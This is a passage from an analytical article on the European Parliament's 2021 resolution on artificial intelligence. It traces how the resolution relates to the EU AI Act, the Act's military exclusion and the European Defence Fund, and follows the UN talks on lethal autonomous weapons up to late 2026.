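The AI Act, which excludes military systems, bans some practices and regulates others as "high-risk". Its high-risk list, Annex III, includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It moved that date from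 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported.

| Subject | Parliament's request in January 2021 | AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban on mass scoring by public authorities to restrict rights | Ban for public and private bodies if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context | 2 February 2025 |
| Real-time biometric identification | Assess a moratorium, then consider one | Ban on police use in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent grave threats, or locate suspects in serious crimes | 2 February 2025 |
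| Justice and public services | Risk and impact assessments before use | High-risk rules; public bodies must assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight | Humans take final court decisions; challenges resolved without AI | Trained staff must be able to override or stop the system; no right to an AI-free challenge | 2 December 2027 |
| Deepfakes | Creators must label them; strict limits in elections | People who use AI professionally to make them must disclose it, with lighter duties for art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
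| Explanation | Explainable algorithms and notice to the person affected | Right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |

The last date is uncertain because the right to an explanation is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But the right covers decisions made with Annex III systems, so it probably has little effect until the classification rules apply. The deadline for AI in medical devices and other regulated products is later, on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

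The AI Act goes further than Parliament asked on social scoring because its ban also covers private companies. It also goes further on facial recognition in one respect, since it bans live identification for law enforcement, with exceptions, while Parliament had asked only for a study and a possible pause. Using an exception requires a national law and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or independent authority. However, police can still search recorded footage under the Act's high-risk rules, and the Act does not suspend facial recognition in schools or hospitals.

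Until the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the claimant in the benefits example gains little from it and has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law. From December 2027, the office will have to tell people that it uses a high-risk system, explain the system's role on request, and assign competent staff to oversee it. The office may have longer if it already uses the software, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance.

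### Resemblance and influence

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after Parliament's vote. The bill included bans on social scoring and, as Engadget's *European Parliament calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces* reported, on remote biometric identification in public places. Lebreton had expected the resolution to be influential, according to *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

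The timing makes this doubtful. Agence Europe reported in October 2020 that the Commission's work programme already included planned legislation on AI and fundamental rights. In June 2019, the Commission's expert group had recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring. Parliament's ethics resolution of October 2020 is also more likely to have had an influence than Lebreton's. It called directly for a comprehensive regulatory framework, and its annex contained draft legal articles, including one on privacy and biometric recognition.

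Parliament had more power over the law once negotiations began, because the Act needed its approval. In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament included a right to an explanation and a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, neither of which was in the Commission's proposal. Both resemble the requests in paragraphs 58 and 62. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, had voted in 2020 for the internal market and civil liberties opinions on Lebreton's report. Their votes show that they knew and supported these ideas, but members had also pursued them in other resolutions. The Act did not include the right to a challenge without AI, one of the resolution's more unusual requests.

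## How the resolution was received and what followed on military AI

In a statement carried by the technology news site Silicon Republic, Lebreton described the report as preparation for the Commission's proposal for an AI law. He said the report's main principle was that AI may help people to decide or act but must never relieve them of responsibility.

Most reporters read the text as a ban. Silicon Republic opened with the call to prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems and did not mention that Parliament also allowed them as a last resort. Tigner's *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, in Janes, also reported a demand for prohibition, and described the narrow adoption as "overwhelming". The Defense Post's *EU Adopts Ethical Guidelines for Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* was closer to the text, giving the last-resort rule first and limiting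 the prohibition to weapons without meaningful human control. Parliament's press service had also presented the text as a ban, which probably explains most of the coverage.

The defence news site Bruxelles2 asked in a headline whether the red line on killer robots had been crossed, and called Parliament's position firm but "still considered too weak for some". That description best fits the Socialists, who had also spoken of a red line on the day of the vote. The Left's objection was more basic. One of its members had proposed a ban on all military AI, and a study the group had commissioned on AI in EU defence programmes appeared five days before the vote. The Defense Post mentioned critics who feared that rearmament with autonomous systems would bring new forms of surveillance and propaganda to Europe and revive conflicts between major powers. Firmer wording on human control would not satisfy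 these critics, because drones under full human control would still be part of that rearmament.

Later commentary has treated the 2018 resolution as more important than the 2021 one. The European Student Think Tank argued in 2025 that the EU had not changed its definition of LAWS since 2018 and needed a new one. It favoured a definition by Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) that takes account of a weapon's autonomy, adaptability, purpose and degree of human control. However, the 2018 definition came from a non-binding resolution, so it was never the EU's legal definition.

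### The AI Act's military exclusion

The Commission formally replied to the resolution in July 2021, in a document that the European Parliament's procedure file lists as SP(2021)223. By then, the Commission had proposed an AI Act that excluded military systems.

Excluding military uses went against one of Parliament's main requests. According to Parliament's summary of the resolution, it had called for a common European legal framework, with harmonised definitions and ethical principles, that would include military uses. The exclusion widened during the negotiations, and under Article 2(3) of the final Act it covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

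Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, gives three reasons why the EU's AI Act excludes military AI. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security and the defence of territory to the member states. The EU's common defence policy has its own chapter in the same treaty. The Act's drafters also considered public international law a better framework for regulating military AI.

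The treaty argument is strong because the EU cannot adopt legislative acts under its common foreign and security policy, so the military rules Parliament wanted would have been very hard to put into an ordinary regulation. The appeal to international law is less convincing. International humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, but the UN convention on conventional weapons has no protocol on autonomous ones, as Pribetich (2026) pointed out to the French National Assembly in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*. The drafters therefore left the subject to a body of law in which states had not agreed on any specific rules.

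Digital rights groups objected mainly to the words "national security", which a government could invoke to keep surveillance software outside the Act. Another difficulty is that civilians and militaries use much of the same technology. Pribetich notes that armies can quickly adopt civilian advances in computer vision and machine learning. The Act could cover vehicle-recognition software in a police camera but exempt the same software in a loitering munition, where a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

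### The European Defence Fund

The EU has a binding rule on funding for lethal autonomous weapons. The European Defence Fund has a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, and its regulation bars support for developing such weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when "carrying out strikes against humans". The Fund may still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

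This rule did not come from Lebreton's report. Parliament had approved nearly the same exclusion in April 2019, and it reached a political agreement with the Council on the whole regulation in December 2020. When members voted on the resolution, which has a similar exclusion in paragraph 41, the regulation needed only formal adoption.

The wording leaves gaps. The test is whether control is possible, so a company could argue that an abort button is enough even if the operator rarely has time to use it. The rule also covers only strikes against humans. The manufacturer of a munition that targets military trucks could say that the weapon attacks equipment, even though the trucks will usually have drivers inside. The defensive exception, which would cover defences against rockets, is easier to justify.

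### No common European position

In paragraphs 27 and 35, Parliament asked EU governments to adopt a common position on LAWS, which they had not done by June 2026. The EU makes joint statements of general principle at the UN talks in Geneva, but its members have kept their own policies on what a treaty should contain. According to Pribetich, the talks relied mainly on national positions that were sometimes "dispersées" (scattered).

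On 17 June 2026, the French National Assembly's European affairs committee adopted a proposal that called for both a treaty and a common EU position. Pribetich, a Socialist, was its rapporteur. The proposal also describes stronger European defence capabilities as an essential objective. Emmanuel Maurel, who had been the Left's shadow rapporteur on Lebreton's report, was by then a member of the committee.

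France's policy shows why a common position is difficult. The French government rejects weapons that can change their own rules of use or attack without human validation. It accepts weapons with some autonomy if commanders define the situations of use in advance and a human makes the final decision to attack. Pribetich considers this distinction too formal because states could build weapons that stay just below the legal threshold and raise their autonomy quickly in wartime, much as some countries could move quickly from a civilian nuclear programme to a bomb. He prefers to test whether human control is real and whether it is possible to identify who exercises it. This is close to what Parliament wanted, but governments would still have to decide what counts as real control.

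### The UN talks

Parliament also wanted a binding international instrument (paragraph 49) and wanted states to work towards an agreement through the CCW (paragraph 28). The convention's members had created a group of governmental experts on LAWS in 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft the content of an agreement but not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

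The Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text" that delegates revised from session to session. The May 2025 version described LAWS broadly, as systems that can select and attack a target without a person intervening, which is closer to the Red Cross's definition than to Parliament's. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported using it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts' chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of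 trying to weaken it.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons that created an additional forum for discussions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots* (2024). The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved that text by 161 votes to 3. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5 for another resolution, which urged CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2026 resolution received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities are large and fairly stable, but the Assembly can only recommend a treaty, and any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision there.

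CCW members had to decide on negotiations at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Italy, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland but not France, Germany or Italy, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). These EU governments agreed on the need for negotiations and differed mainly over the timetable.

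*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate changed over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, with support from a clear majority |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" still in the draft, but in brackets beside weaker alternatives |
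| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

At UN talks on AI "killer robots", Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the final decision was to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year.

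Parliament got talks about an instrument in the forum it had chosen, the CCW, but no commitment to make the result binding. The forum was part of the problem, because it works by consensus, which gives a veto to the states that most want freedom to develop these weapons. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Pribetich argues that a treaty with enough members can still influence military doctrine and industry in countries that stay out. That may be true, but a member at war with a non-member would have a strong reason to leave the treaty or ignore it.

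### Parliament's priorities after the invasion of Ukraine

On 22 January 2026, five years after the vote on Lebreton's report, Parliament adopted a resolution on drones by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. Parliament's official summary, *Drones and new systems of warfare*, begins with drone warfare in Ukraine and other conflicts. According to Parliament, the spread of precision strikes has permanently changed the battlefield and what the EU needs for its defence. After the committee vote, the rapporteur, Reinis Pozņaks of the ECR, said Europe could no longer rely on structures from a "bygone era" (ECR Group, *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*).

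In 2021, members started from international law and asked what place AI weapons could have under it, whereas in 2026 they started from the threat and asked what European forces needed. The 2026 approach to autonomous weapons is softer, though it does not withdraw the demand for a ban. The vote also bears on the earlier question of whether Lebreton's report lost support because of his party. Pozņaks belonged to the ECR, a group on the nationalist right, and still won 77% of the votes, including abstentions. The comparison is imperfect because other groups cooperated more readily with the ECR than with Lebreton's group, and the 2024 election had changed Parliament's membership.

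On 12 November 2026, four days before the Geneva conference opened, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions and public administration that kept more of its older language. Members insisted on human oversight and said AI should not replace human political responsibility, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). They also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, a much less specific demand than a ban on killer robots.

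### Whether the resolution had an effect of its own

Parliament had already requested in 2018 much of what it wanted on weapons in 2021. A government's later move in that direction would therefore not show which resolution, if either, had influenced it. France and Germany, for example, proposed a non-binding political declaration on autonomous weapons in 2017, and by October 2026 both wanted a negotiating mandate. In the meantime, the Red Cross had proposed new rules, the General Assembly had voted repeatedly, and drones had become central to the war in Ukraine. Any of these is a more likely cause of the change than a non-binding resolution.

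Better evidence of influence would come from the requests that were new in 2021, such as the last-resort rule and the published procedures for authorising LAWS. If a Council decision or a government's working paper in Geneva adopted one of these and cited the resolution, Parliament would have a good claim to have influenced it. A mention in a Commission proposal would be weaker evidence, because the Commission routinely lists Parliament's resolutions as background. The Commission's explanatory memorandum for the AI Act proposal lists Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on ethics, liability and copyright, and its 2021 work on criminal matters and education, but not the January 2021 resolution.

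Even explicit credit from the Commission would not prove that a resolution influenced policy. In its reply to the drones resolution, the European Commission (2026) stated that its action plan on drone security included recommendations from Parliament, but it had adopted that plan on 11 February, only 20 days after the vote. Members may have influenced the plan earlier, while the report was in committee, but the final resolution can hardly have changed it much.

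Politicians have at least used the 2021 resolution as support. Pribetich cites it to show that the EU already has a political basis for seeking a treaty, and says it reaffirms the 2018 position. In that passage he mentions human responsibility and control procedures but omits the conditions under which LAWS would be lawful. His footnote mistitles the resolution as one "on lethal autonomous weapon systems".

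Restating a demand can help its supporters, who can show that a newly elected Parliament still agrees. But the majority had shrunk since 2018, and the new text also set conditions for using LAWS, so a government that opposes a ban could cite the resolution too.
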